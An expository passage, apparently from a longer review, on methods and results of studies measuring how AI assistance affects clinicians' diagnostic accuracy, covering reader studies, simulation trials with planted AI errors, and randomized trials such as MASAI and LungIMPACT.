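None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. Some radiologists became less accurate with some tools at detecting lung nodules and fluid around the lungs because they raised more false alarms. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. Since confidence rose without a consistent gain in accuracy, users' feelings about an assistant are not a reliable way to judge it.

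The study's main strength is that consecutive patients give a realistic mixture of cases. Its reference standard was weaker because it relied on the final clinical reports, with CT findings where available, so if a radiologist and an AI spotted a real nodule that the report had missed, it counted as a false alarm. The washout was 14 days, half of what the FDA recommends. Five radiologists, four tools and five kinds of abnormality allow 100 comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance unless the team corrected for this. The overall lack of improvement is therefore more informative than the results for particular pairs of radiologist and tool.

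### Pooled results for cancer imaging

Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found 34 reader studies of chest X-rays, CT and MRI and pooled 23 of them. Average sensitivity was 67% without AI and 79% with it, and average specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it.

Both measures rose, so the AI seems to have helped readers tell ill patients from healthy ones. In a model with one bell curve for ill patients and another of equal width for healthy ones, the distance between their centers grew from about 1.36 to 1.93 standard deviations. In the reader study of CAD with 19 radiologists, it grew only from 0.50 to 0.51.

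There are good reasons to expect smaller gains in a clinic. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies. The median number of readers was between five and six, and some studies had only two. Four studies had readers revise their answers immediately with the AI, and four others did not report any steps to keep readers from remembering the cases. Some case sets were unlike those in ordinary practice. In one study of chest X-rays, three-quarters of the patients had lung cancer. In another, 12 junior doctors read scans from 28 patients. Teams whose AI did not help may also have been less likely to publish.

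### How reading in a laboratory differs from practice

Radiologists behave differently in a study than at work, which researchers call the laboratory effect. *The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared nine radiologists' readings of mammograms in the clinic and in a laboratory. The radiologists did better on average in the clinic and differed less from one another there. A laboratory study may therefore exaggerate how much room there is for AI to improve their readings.

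Part of the difference may come from missing information. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* points out that readers in these studies often see only the image, or the image and the AI's output, while a doctor at work may also have the patient's history and other test results. Leaving these out isolates the effect of the AI but may also make it look more useful, because the AI supplies hints that the history would have given anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by providing the usual records and equipment, though they cannot easily reproduce the interruptions and time pressure of a normal day.

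The prevalence of disease also affects how often readers miss it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't See It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, with cancer in half of the cases, and missed only 12%.

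This may be because people who expect more disease call a case positive more readily, and not because the radiologists could see more in the session. That would fit an earlier experiment by Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003), *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, which found no significant change in the AUC as the prevalence varied from 2% to 28%. The AUC is therefore probably a safer measure than sensitivity in an enriched set, which is one reason to include it.

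But a stable AUC for unaided readers does not guarantee that the effect of AI is stable. If an AI has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about one in eight of its flags is correct among screened women, compared with 19 in 20 in a set where half of the women have cancer. Readers who notice during the study that most flags are correct have good reason to accept them. In a screening clinic, the same readers might learn to dismiss flags, including useful ones, and so benefit less from the AI.

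Researchers can limit this effect by enriching the test set less and by not telling readers the prevalence, although readers soon notice when half the cases are abnormal. Hiding test cases in routine work, as Evans and colleagues did, comes closer to normal conditions. However, it is slow, and the hospital has to make sure that nobody acts on the diagnosis of a test case.

The effect of memory depends on the design. If every reader works unaided first and with AI later, familiarity with the cases makes the AI look better. In a balanced crossover, memory is more likely to hide a benefit. Readers who had the AI first may remember what it showed them and do better unaided, and those who worked unaided first may repeat their earlier answer regardless of the AI. A long washout and a new case order reduce these effects, especially with routine images that look alike. Showing each reader each case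 only once, with AI or without it, removes them completely, but the study then needs more readings because it can't compare the same person on the same case.

The hardest distortion to remove is that readers know their answers will not affect any patient. The FDA warns that this may change how they read. Some may take less care or accept the AI's answer too easily, while others may recall more people because a false alarm would harm no one. Asking readers for a decision, such as whether to recall the patient, makes the task more realistic, but they are still not responsible for the outcome. Developers of AI for colonoscopy have instead run prospective studies in which doctors examined real patients with or without the software. The doctors' decisions in such studies affect patients, but researchers usually cannot see how the same doctor would have judged the same patient both ways.

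## Simulation-based trials: written cases, acted patients and planted AI errors

A radiologist can usually reread an X-ray after a month without remembering it. Written case histories are harder to forget, especially those with a surprising diagnosis. Researchers testing AI that works from a patient's history therefore tend to run simulation-based trials in which each clinician sees a case only once, with or without the AI, chosen at random.

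### Three things called simulation

Most of these trials use written cases, also called vignettes. Every clinician gets the same facts about the same patient, the researchers know the answer, and mistakes harm nobody. But the case writer has already done part of the diagnostic work by choosing which facts to include. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, point out that their cases supplied information doctors normally have to gather by taking a history, examining the patient and choosing tests. They add that language models often train on similar texts, which may give the AI an advantage it would not have with real patients. Written cases can show how clinicians weigh an AI's advice when given the facts, but not whether they would have gathered the right facts themselves.

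In the second kind of simulation, an actor learns a case and tells every clinician the same story, giving details only when asked. This can show whether an AI helps the clinician ask better questions or distracts them from the patient. Actors can't reproduce most physical signs, and the clinician still knows that nobody is ill. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a Spanish study, a voice-enabled language model played the patient instead of an actor. This let the doctors take part from home, but in 16 of the 260 consultations the simulated patient strayed from its instructions.

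The third kind replaces the people with computer models. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) tested six language models on 1,273 medical exam questions, some presented by simulated patients with cognitive biases. The biased consultations made the models much less accurate. No doctor took part, so the study shows how the models respond to such patients but not how clinicians would use them.

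A computer model that replaces the clinician relies on assumptions about how often doctors accept useful flags and drop correct findings, which is what a trial is supposed to measure. Such models are still useful for planning. Everett's team chose its sample size using simulations based on data from an earlier trial.

### Choosing the cases

The earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The team started with 105 cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Four doctors each read at least 50 cases and proposed at least 10, avoiding exceedingly rare diseases and cases with few plausible diagnoses. Pilot sessions showed that participants could finish at most six in an hour, so the team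 chose six. It also reworded phrases that gave the answer away, describing "livedo reticularis", for example, as a purple, red, lacy rash.

Other trials have used published cases or fewer cases. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026) describes a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model with European approval for medical use. The trial used three cases from published reports, so the cases and their answers may already have been in the model's training data. Each case also determines a third of the result.

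### Scoring the answers

For each case, Goh and colleagues asked doctors to list three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. The 19-point rubric gives 3 points for plausible diagnoses, 12 for the findings, 2 for the final diagnosis and 2 for the next steps.

This rewards good reasoning, but a score of 76% does not mean that 76% of diagnoses were right. A doctor who got everything except the final diagnosis right would score 17 out of 19, or 89%. An AI that helps doctors list the relevant findings could raise the score without making the final diagnosis more accurate.

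Counting correct diagnoses is simpler, but researchers have to decide in advance how many guesses to allow. In the Spanish study, doctors could submit up to three diagnoses and succeeded if any of them was right. This rule suits a consultation that ends before any laboratory tests, when the doctor mainly needs to keep the right diagnosis in mind. It also favours an assistant that just suggests more possibilities. With AI, the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis at all rose by 12.3 percentage points. The share in which the doctor listed it first rose by 9.2 points, which could have been due to chance.

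Graders should not know which answers came from the AI group. In Goh's trial, two doctors scored each case separately and discussed any scores that differed by more than 10%. The team also mixed in answers that GPT-4 had produced alone. Graders may still recognize AI-written phrasing, so a team could have an assistant put every answer into the same plain format before grading.

### Randomizing clinicians and allowing for repeated cases

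Goh's team randomized senior doctors and doctors in training separately, so each group of 25 had 13 senior doctors and 12 in training. Everett's team randomized whole sessions of up to five clinicians and ended up with 27 clinicians in one group and 43 in the other. The Spanish team randomized each consultation, so every doctor worked both with and without the AI, and habits from one condition could have carried over to the other.

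The 50 doctors in Goh's study gave 244 answers, but answers from the same doctor tend to be similar. The intracluster correlation measures how similar they are, and Goh and colleagues expected it to be between 0.05 and 0.15. With about five cases per doctor, a correlation of 0.15 would multiply the variance of the average score by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.15 = 1.6. The 244 answers would then give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

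Researchers usually allow for this with a mixed-effects model, which treats each score as a sum:

score = average + effect of the AI + doctor's ability + difficulty of the case + chance

This form of the model treats the AI's effect as the same on every case. If the AI solves some cases and misleads doctors on others, a trial with six cases gives only a rough estimate of its average effect, and the model's confidence interval will be too narrow.

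### What the trials found

The differences in this table are adjusted, except in the last row. They are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trial | Clinicians | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 | Reasoning score (median) | 74% | 76% | +2 (−4 to 8) |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 70 in both rows | Reasoning score (mean) | 75% | 85% | +9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
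| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 70 in both rows | Reasoning score (mean) | 75% | 82% | +6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* | 13 | Correct diagnosis among up to three | 62.3% | 74.6% | +12.3 (2.7 to 22.6) |
| Prof. Valmed trial | 82 | Correct first diagnosis | 35.0% | 33.3% | −1.7 (not significant) |

Goh's result is consistent with GPT-4 helping doctors, because the confidence interval reaches 8 points, the gain the team designed the trial to detect. But GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, so the doctors made little use of what it could offer. All 22 surviving transcripts show that they consulted it. They may have gained little because they wrote their own questions, while the researchers had refined the instructions they used to test GPT-4 alone.

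In a trial of treatment decisions by 92 physicians, GPT-4 assistance raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026).

Everett's team compared first and second opinions from AI on the same six cases as Goh's, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the clinician's and criticize both. The 75% in the table is the average for the first answers of the 43 clinicians who then got the AI's second opinion, not the average of a separate control group. The gain of 6.8 points is therefore a before-and-after difference, like those in the sequential studies of CAD, and may partly reflect the extra look at the case. The gain of 9.9 points is a difference between randomized groups, but the clinicians who supplied the baseline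 knew they would get the AI's help.

The team credits the collaborative design for the improvement over Goh's result. That is plausible, but the participants also differed. In Everett's trial, 39% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than the team intended, which limits how many of the clinician's mistakes it could catch. The team instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers. But in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

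A trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found a much larger gain. All 58 doctors had taken a course on using language models, and those given a model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. The researchers concluded that such training is essential, but both groups had it, so the trial can't show how much it added. The control group's score was also far below the 74–75% in the American trials, which left more room for improvement.

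In the Spanish study, 13 family doctors each handled 20 difficult cases. The AI listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The team told doctors not to look anything up, with or without the AI, while Goh's control group could use Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The team acknowledges that the gain of 12.3 points is therefore probably larger than it would be against ordinary practice. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

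The same study reports a gain of 44 points with AI in the hardest quarter of cases and a loss of 8 points in the easiest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it has the same flaw as the lung-pathology study. The team judged a case's difficulty by how often the study's own unassisted doctors got it wrong.

The Prof. Valmed trial, by Johannes Knitza of Philipps-Universität Marburg and colleagues, shows why a control group matters. Doctors in the AI group had the right diagnosis in 22% of cases before they consulted the software and in 33% afterwards. Without a control group, the software would have appeared to improve accuracy by 11 percentage points, but doctors using their usual resources did just as well.

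Doctors took 94 seconds per case with the AI and 206 without it. Equal accuracy in half the time would be valuable in a busy clinic, but it could also mean that doctors stopped thinking sooner. Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same as the doctors who used it. Exploratory analyses suggested substantial over-reliance, meaning that doctors accepted wrong advice when they would not have made the same error alone. Doctors' average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 39% to 57% with the AI, well above their accuracy.

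AI does not always save time, even within the same specialty. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students were more accurate with a language model than with conventional resources, but took 505 seconds per case rather than 287. Students using the model also did better than the model alone.

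### Planting wrong advice

An accurate AI makes too few mistakes for researchers to see how clinicians respond to them, as in the lung-pathology study. In a simulation, researchers can plant wrong advice, which they could not ethically do with real patients.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 American hospital clinicians written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each worked on two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the team had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient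 was 80 or older.

Clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3.

The trial also tested a proposed remedy by showing half of the clinicians a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The heatmaps for biased predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients, which should have been a warning. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heatmaps. This was 2.3 points less than the fall without them, a difference that could easily have been chance.

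In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in a language model's advice. An earlier version is titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases, and consulting the advice was optional. One group was offered ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other was offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

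The group whose AI output contained planted errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI. The errors therefore lowered scores even though the doctors had taken the training course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course made the drop smaller.

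The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where they got the same advice, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points. That difference is between doctors given wrong advice and doctors given right advice. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference is the benefit of good advice, which the first group missed.

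The Spanish team supplied this missing baseline by running the AI in the background during the unassisted consultations and recording what it would have suggested. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 where the doctor could not. So doctors often make the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which suggests over-reliance but does not establish it.

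### How the error rate sets the result

Suppose that correct advice raises doctors' accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with no AI, and wrong advice lowers it by 14. If the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the average effect is

12 × (1 − *p*) − 14 × *p*

| Share of cases with wrong advice | Average effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | +10.7 points |
| 10% | +9.4 points |
| 25% | +5.5 points |
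| 50% | −1.0 point |

The same doctors with the same habits would seem to gain a lot from the AI in one trial and lose slightly in another. The effect is zero when *p*, the share of cases with AI errors, is 12/(12 + 14), or about 46%. A trial with errors in half of its cases can measure the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice separately, but its overall average doesn't show whether a clinic should buy the AI.

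Researchers can instead reweight the results. They first run the AI alone on consecutive patients from the clinic that might use it, to estimate how often it is wrong there. Then they put that rate into the formula, along with the trial's separate estimates for right and wrong advice.

For Jabbour's trial, giving the standard and biased predictions equal weight produces an average accuracy loss of 4.2 points. If only one prediction in ten came from the biased model, clinicians would gain about 1.5 points, and the gain would disappear at about 20%. The share of biased predictions is different from the share of wrong ones because the standard model also made mistakes.

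Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums, then showed them the same photographs with diagnoses that seemed to come from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the diagnoses, which were right for 18 photographs and wrong for 3. Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% where the advice was right and fell from 41% to 25% where it was wrong. Weighted by the number of photographs, these changes average out to a gain of about 11 percentage points, which matches the overall rise from 64% to 75%.

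It also matters which cases the AI gets wrong. The three photographs with wrong advice were harder, since participants got only 41% of them right unaided. Wrong advice on easier photographs could have lowered accuracy more, because participants would have got more of those right unaided. Planted errors should therefore fall on the kinds of cases that the real AI gets wrong, and the simplest way to do this is to use its real mistakes.

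The AI can also have a high error rate in a trial where nobody planted errors. In the Japanese trial reported in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, the AI listed ten possible diagnoses for each of 16 written cases, and the correct diagnosis was missing from eight of the lists. In the Spanish study, the AI's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of 260 consultations (38%), partly because the team had chosen difficult cases. Researchers should report the error rate in such trials as they would for planted errors.

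### When errors are rare

Reweighting assumes that doctors respond to each piece of advice in the same way however often the AI is wrong, which may not be true. A doctor who notices mistakes in three of six cases has good reason to become suspicious and check everything, which reduces the harm from wrong advice but also the benefit from right advice. After weeks of seeing the AI be right, a doctor may stop checking, so each of its rare errors could do more harm than the trial suggests.

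*Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that built up this kind of trust before testing it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No group saw wrong suggestions from the start, so the experiment can't show how much the run of correct suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

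Researchers can at least calculate a worst case. In the example above, suppose doctors are right 70% of the time without AI and copy every wrong suggestion when errors are rare. Wrong advice would then lower accuracy by 70 points instead of 14. With errors in 10% of cases, the average effect would be 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 70, or +3.8 points, so the AI would still help overall. With the smaller benefit in Jabbour's trial, the same calculation gives 0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 73, a loss of 4.7 points. Over-reliance is therefore most dangerous when correct advice improves accuracy only slightly. An average can also hide serious harm, since one missed heart attack may matter more than several correct diagnoses of minor illness.

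A more direct test is to randomize clinicians to different AI error rates, such as 5% and 30%, and compare how they respond to the same wrong suggestion. This takes many more than six cases per person, because at 5% a clinician would see one error in every 20 cases on average. A simpler version gives everyone the same wrong suggestion but varies how many correct ones come before it. If accuracy on that case falls as the run of correct suggestions gets longer, the reweighted estimate understates the harm from rare errors.

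## Randomized trials in routine care

A randomized trial in routine care involves real patients, so a wrong decision has its usual consequences, unlike in a simulation. It also covers what happens after the diagnosis, such as how long a patient waits for a scan. However, researchers cannot choose the cases, rarely learn what every patient really had, and need far more people than they would for a simulation.

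### What to randomize

Researchers can randomly assign the AI to patients, single readings, days, clinicians or whole clinics. Smaller units give more independent comparisons from the same number of patients, but they increase the risk of contamination, where the AI also affects people in the comparison group.

If researchers randomize patients, every clinician treats people in both groups, so differences in skill between clinicians cancel out. But a clinician may learn something from the AI with one patient and apply it to a later patient who is supposed to get unassisted care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported signs of such learning in Kenyan clinics. The AI gave a red alert when it rated an entry in the medical record as seriously wrong. Among clinicians who could see the alerts, the share of visits that started with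 a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The share stayed at 45–50% among the other clinicians, for whom the software ran silently.

Researchers can also have the same image read by different methods, as the CADET II team did with mammograms. This reduces the number of women needed. But a woman whose mammogram is read both ways has only one set of later outcomes, so the team cannot compare interval cancers between the methods.

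Randomizing days suits software that changes how a whole department works, for example by reordering its queue. Clinicians still switch between the two conditions, and unfinished work from one day can carry over to the next.

Randomizing clinicians keeps the habits a clinician forms in one group from affecting the other. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues chose this design for a later trial in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, because clinicians could not realistically switch back and forth between working with and without the AI. Some contamination was still possible because clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings, 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups and had to be left out, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the AI.

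Randomizing whole clinics prevents most of this, but a trial usually has few clinics, and they differ in their patients and staff.

### The cost of clusters

Like answers from the same doctor in a simulation, outcomes for patients in the same cluster tend to be similar. The design effect is the number by which researchers must multiply the sample size to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

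Here *m* is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the intracluster correlation.

Agweyu's trial had 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians, or about 94 patients per clinician. If ρ, the correlation between outcomes of patients who see the same clinician, is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93, so the trial gives about as much information as 5,000 patients randomized individually. Even this small correlation matters because the formula multiplies it by 93, one less than the number of patients per clinician.

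The next table applies the formula to the same 9,691 patients, who attended 16 clinics over 86 days, as if the team had randomized other units.

| Unit | Patients per cluster | Design effect | Equivalent independent patients | Main contamination risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading, both methods on each patient | 1 | Below 1 | More than 9,691 | Clinicians carry lessons between readings |
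| Patient | 1 | 1 | 9,691 | Clinicians carry lessons between patients |
| Day at one clinic | 7 | 1.06 | About 9,100 | Clinicians carry lessons between days, and work spills over |
| Clinician | 94 | 1.93 | About 5,000 | Colleagues talk, and patients see more than one clinician |
| Clinic | 606 | 7.05 | About 1,400 | Staff move between clinics |

The table uses the same ρ throughout, but the correlation is often weaker in larger groups, so the figure for clinics is probably too pessimistic.

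Contamination also increases the number of patients a trial needs. If a share *c* of the AI's effect leaks into the comparison group, the measured effect shrinks by that share, and the trial needs 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many patients. With a leak of 28%, the multiplier is 1.93, the same as for randomizing clinicians in the table. If less than that leaks, randomizing patients requires fewer patients than randomizing clinicians. But extra patients only make the estimate more precise, and with a 28% leak it would still be 28% too small. A team that needs to know the size of the effect may therefore randomize clinicians despite the larger design effect.

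### Why screening trials are huge

Suppose a team hopes that AI will raise cancer detection from 5 to 6 per 1,000 women. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

women. With rates of 0.005 and 0.006, this is 7.85 × 0.01094 ÷ 0.000001, or about 86,000 per group. The whole trial would have 172,000 women, but the comparison would rest on about 430 cancers in one group and 515 in the other. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of women.

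A calculation like this usually rules out randomizing radiologists. If 16 radiologists covered 106,000 women, or about 6,600 each, the design effect would be about 7.6 even with a ρ of 0.001.

### MASAI

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the largest randomized test of AI in breast screening so far. Its team randomized 105,934 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the method in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*.

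The hospital's image system assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew her group, but the radiologists did. Sixteen of them read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, an AI called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. The AI then affected the reading in several ways:

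- One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
- The radiologists could see the score as they read.
- For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the mammogram without marks and then turned on marks around suspicious areas.
- The team told them to recall women in the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The screening results in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The follow-up results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

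| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The team had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher in the AI group, a ratio of 1.20. The measured ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI-supported method was non-inferior because the upper limit of the interval was below 1.20, but the interval included 1, so the trial did not establish that the method reduces interval cancers.

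The upper end of MASAI's confidence interval is just below the margin. The team planned for at least 80% power, presumably on more favourable assumptions than the trial met. With only 175 interval cancers, a trial of two equally good methods would have passed this test about one time in five. MASAI passed because the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the other group, and an equal number would not have been enough.

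The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation. Each is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so 338 ÷ 420 with AI and 262 ÷ 355 without. The totals, 420 and 355, should be about equal in randomized groups of the same size, unless the AI brought some diagnoses forward or found cancers that would never have caused harm. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Given chance variation, the true difference could be anywhere from about 37 fewer to 15 more. Many of the other extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found anyway.

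The types of cancer found are reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, and about half of these were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous. Detection of the lowest grade did not increase. But neither *overdiagnosis* nor death from breast cancer was an endpoint of the trial, as *Augmentation or erosion* points out.

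### What MASAI cannot separate

MASAI is useful to a screening programme that wants to replace double reading with the whole package, but it doesn't show which part of the package found the extra cancers. The table gives two hypothetical explanations of the same total.

| Part of the package | Extra cancers, explanation A | Extra cancers, explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist instead of two for most mammograms | −25 | 0 |
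| Marks on suspicious areas | +75 | +10 |
| Instruction to recall the top 1% | +26 | +66 |
| Total | +76 | +76 |

Under explanation A, a programme could find about 100 more cancers by using the marks and the recall rule while keeping two radiologists for everyone. Under explanation B, a programme that bought the software only for the marks would gain little.

Seeing a low score, such as 2, may have led radiologists to look less carefully. The trial's totals include any cancers missed for this reason, but nobody can count them separately. MASAI also had no group in which one radiologist read without AI, so it cannot measure the two rates in the earlier worked example, the share of useful flags that a reader accepts and the share of correct findings that a reader drops.

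A factorial trial could separate some of these effects. Researchers would randomize women twice, once to sorting by AI or ordinary double reading, and once to marks or no marks. Every woman would count in both comparisons. The trial would again have to be large, because each part has a smaller effect than the whole. If one part accounted for half of MASAI's gain, the trial would have to distinguish 5.7 cancers per 1,000 from 6.4, which takes about 190,000 women on each side of the comparison.

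The radiologists looked at each mammogram before turning on the marks, so a cheaper but weaker option is to record their decision at that point and again afterwards. This is the sequential design used for CAD, and it has the same difficulty detecting losses.

### LungIMPACT

The English trial LungIMPACT isolated the effect of using AI to prioritize chest X-rays, not the effect of AI assistance on diagnostic accuracy. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested at five NHS trusts. The qXR software examined all of them and marked possible abnormalities.

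The team randomized days at each site. On some days, the software also alerted staff to X-rays it classified as abnormal, so they could report on those first. On the other days, X-rays went through the usual queue. The people writing the reports could see the AI's marks in both groups. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time to* (2023), only the timing of the AI's information differed between the groups.

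| Median time from X-ray to | With AI sorting | Without AI sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Among 558 cancers, the average time to diagnosis with sorting was 0.98 times the time without it (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16), a difference that could easily have been chance. The stage of the cancers did not differ significantly either.

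This is unsurprising, because sorting saved about 13 hours in a process that takes around 45 days. The team designed the trial to detect a saving of 10 days, so it could not have detected the benefit even if patients had been diagnosed a full 13 hours sooner. In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, attributes the delay to the steps after the report, such as the CT appointment and the clinic visit. Only 172 patients had a CT scan on the day of their X-ray. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients straight to a CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Faster reporting seems to help when the next step also changes.

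The trial randomized days, but most reports took more than a day, so X-rays from intervention and comparison days probably waited in the same queue. Moving some to the front would then delay others, including some from the comparison group, and exaggerate the 13-hour gain. The analysis also treated every X-ray as independent. This matters little for cancers, since each site had few per day, but the confidence interval for reporting time is probably too narrow.

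LungIMPACT does not test whether AI assistance changes reporters' accuracy, because they had the same assistance in both groups. Whether the AI's marks helped them find more cancers or caused them to miss some, the effect would have been about the same in both groups and would have cancelled out. The team also compared the reports with the AI's output for the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer.

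| | AI judged X-ray abnormal | AI judged X-ray normal |
|---|---|---|
| Report said abnormal | 450 | 22 |
| Report said normal | 53 | 33 |

This looks like the table in the earlier worked example, but here the reporters had access to the AI's output before they wrote their reports. Nobody knows how many of the 450 cancers they would have found alone, or whether they would have reported any of the 33 if the absence of an AI warning had not reassured them. The reporters also may not have rejected a cancer warning in all 53 cases in the lower left, because the AI may have flagged something else on the same X-ray.

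Woznitza's team acknowledges that it did not test the presence or absence of AI, but argues that the results for time to CT make a meaningful difference between AI and no AI unlikely. Those results don't justify that conclusion. Patients whose cancers the reporter and the AI both noticed waited a median of 38 days for a diagnosis, compared with 106 days when only the AI judged the X-ray abnormal and 177 when neither did. Some of the cancers the reporter missed were probably harder to see, but an AI that persuades a reporter to change a normal report could plausibly save a patient weeks, whereas sorting the queue saves hours.

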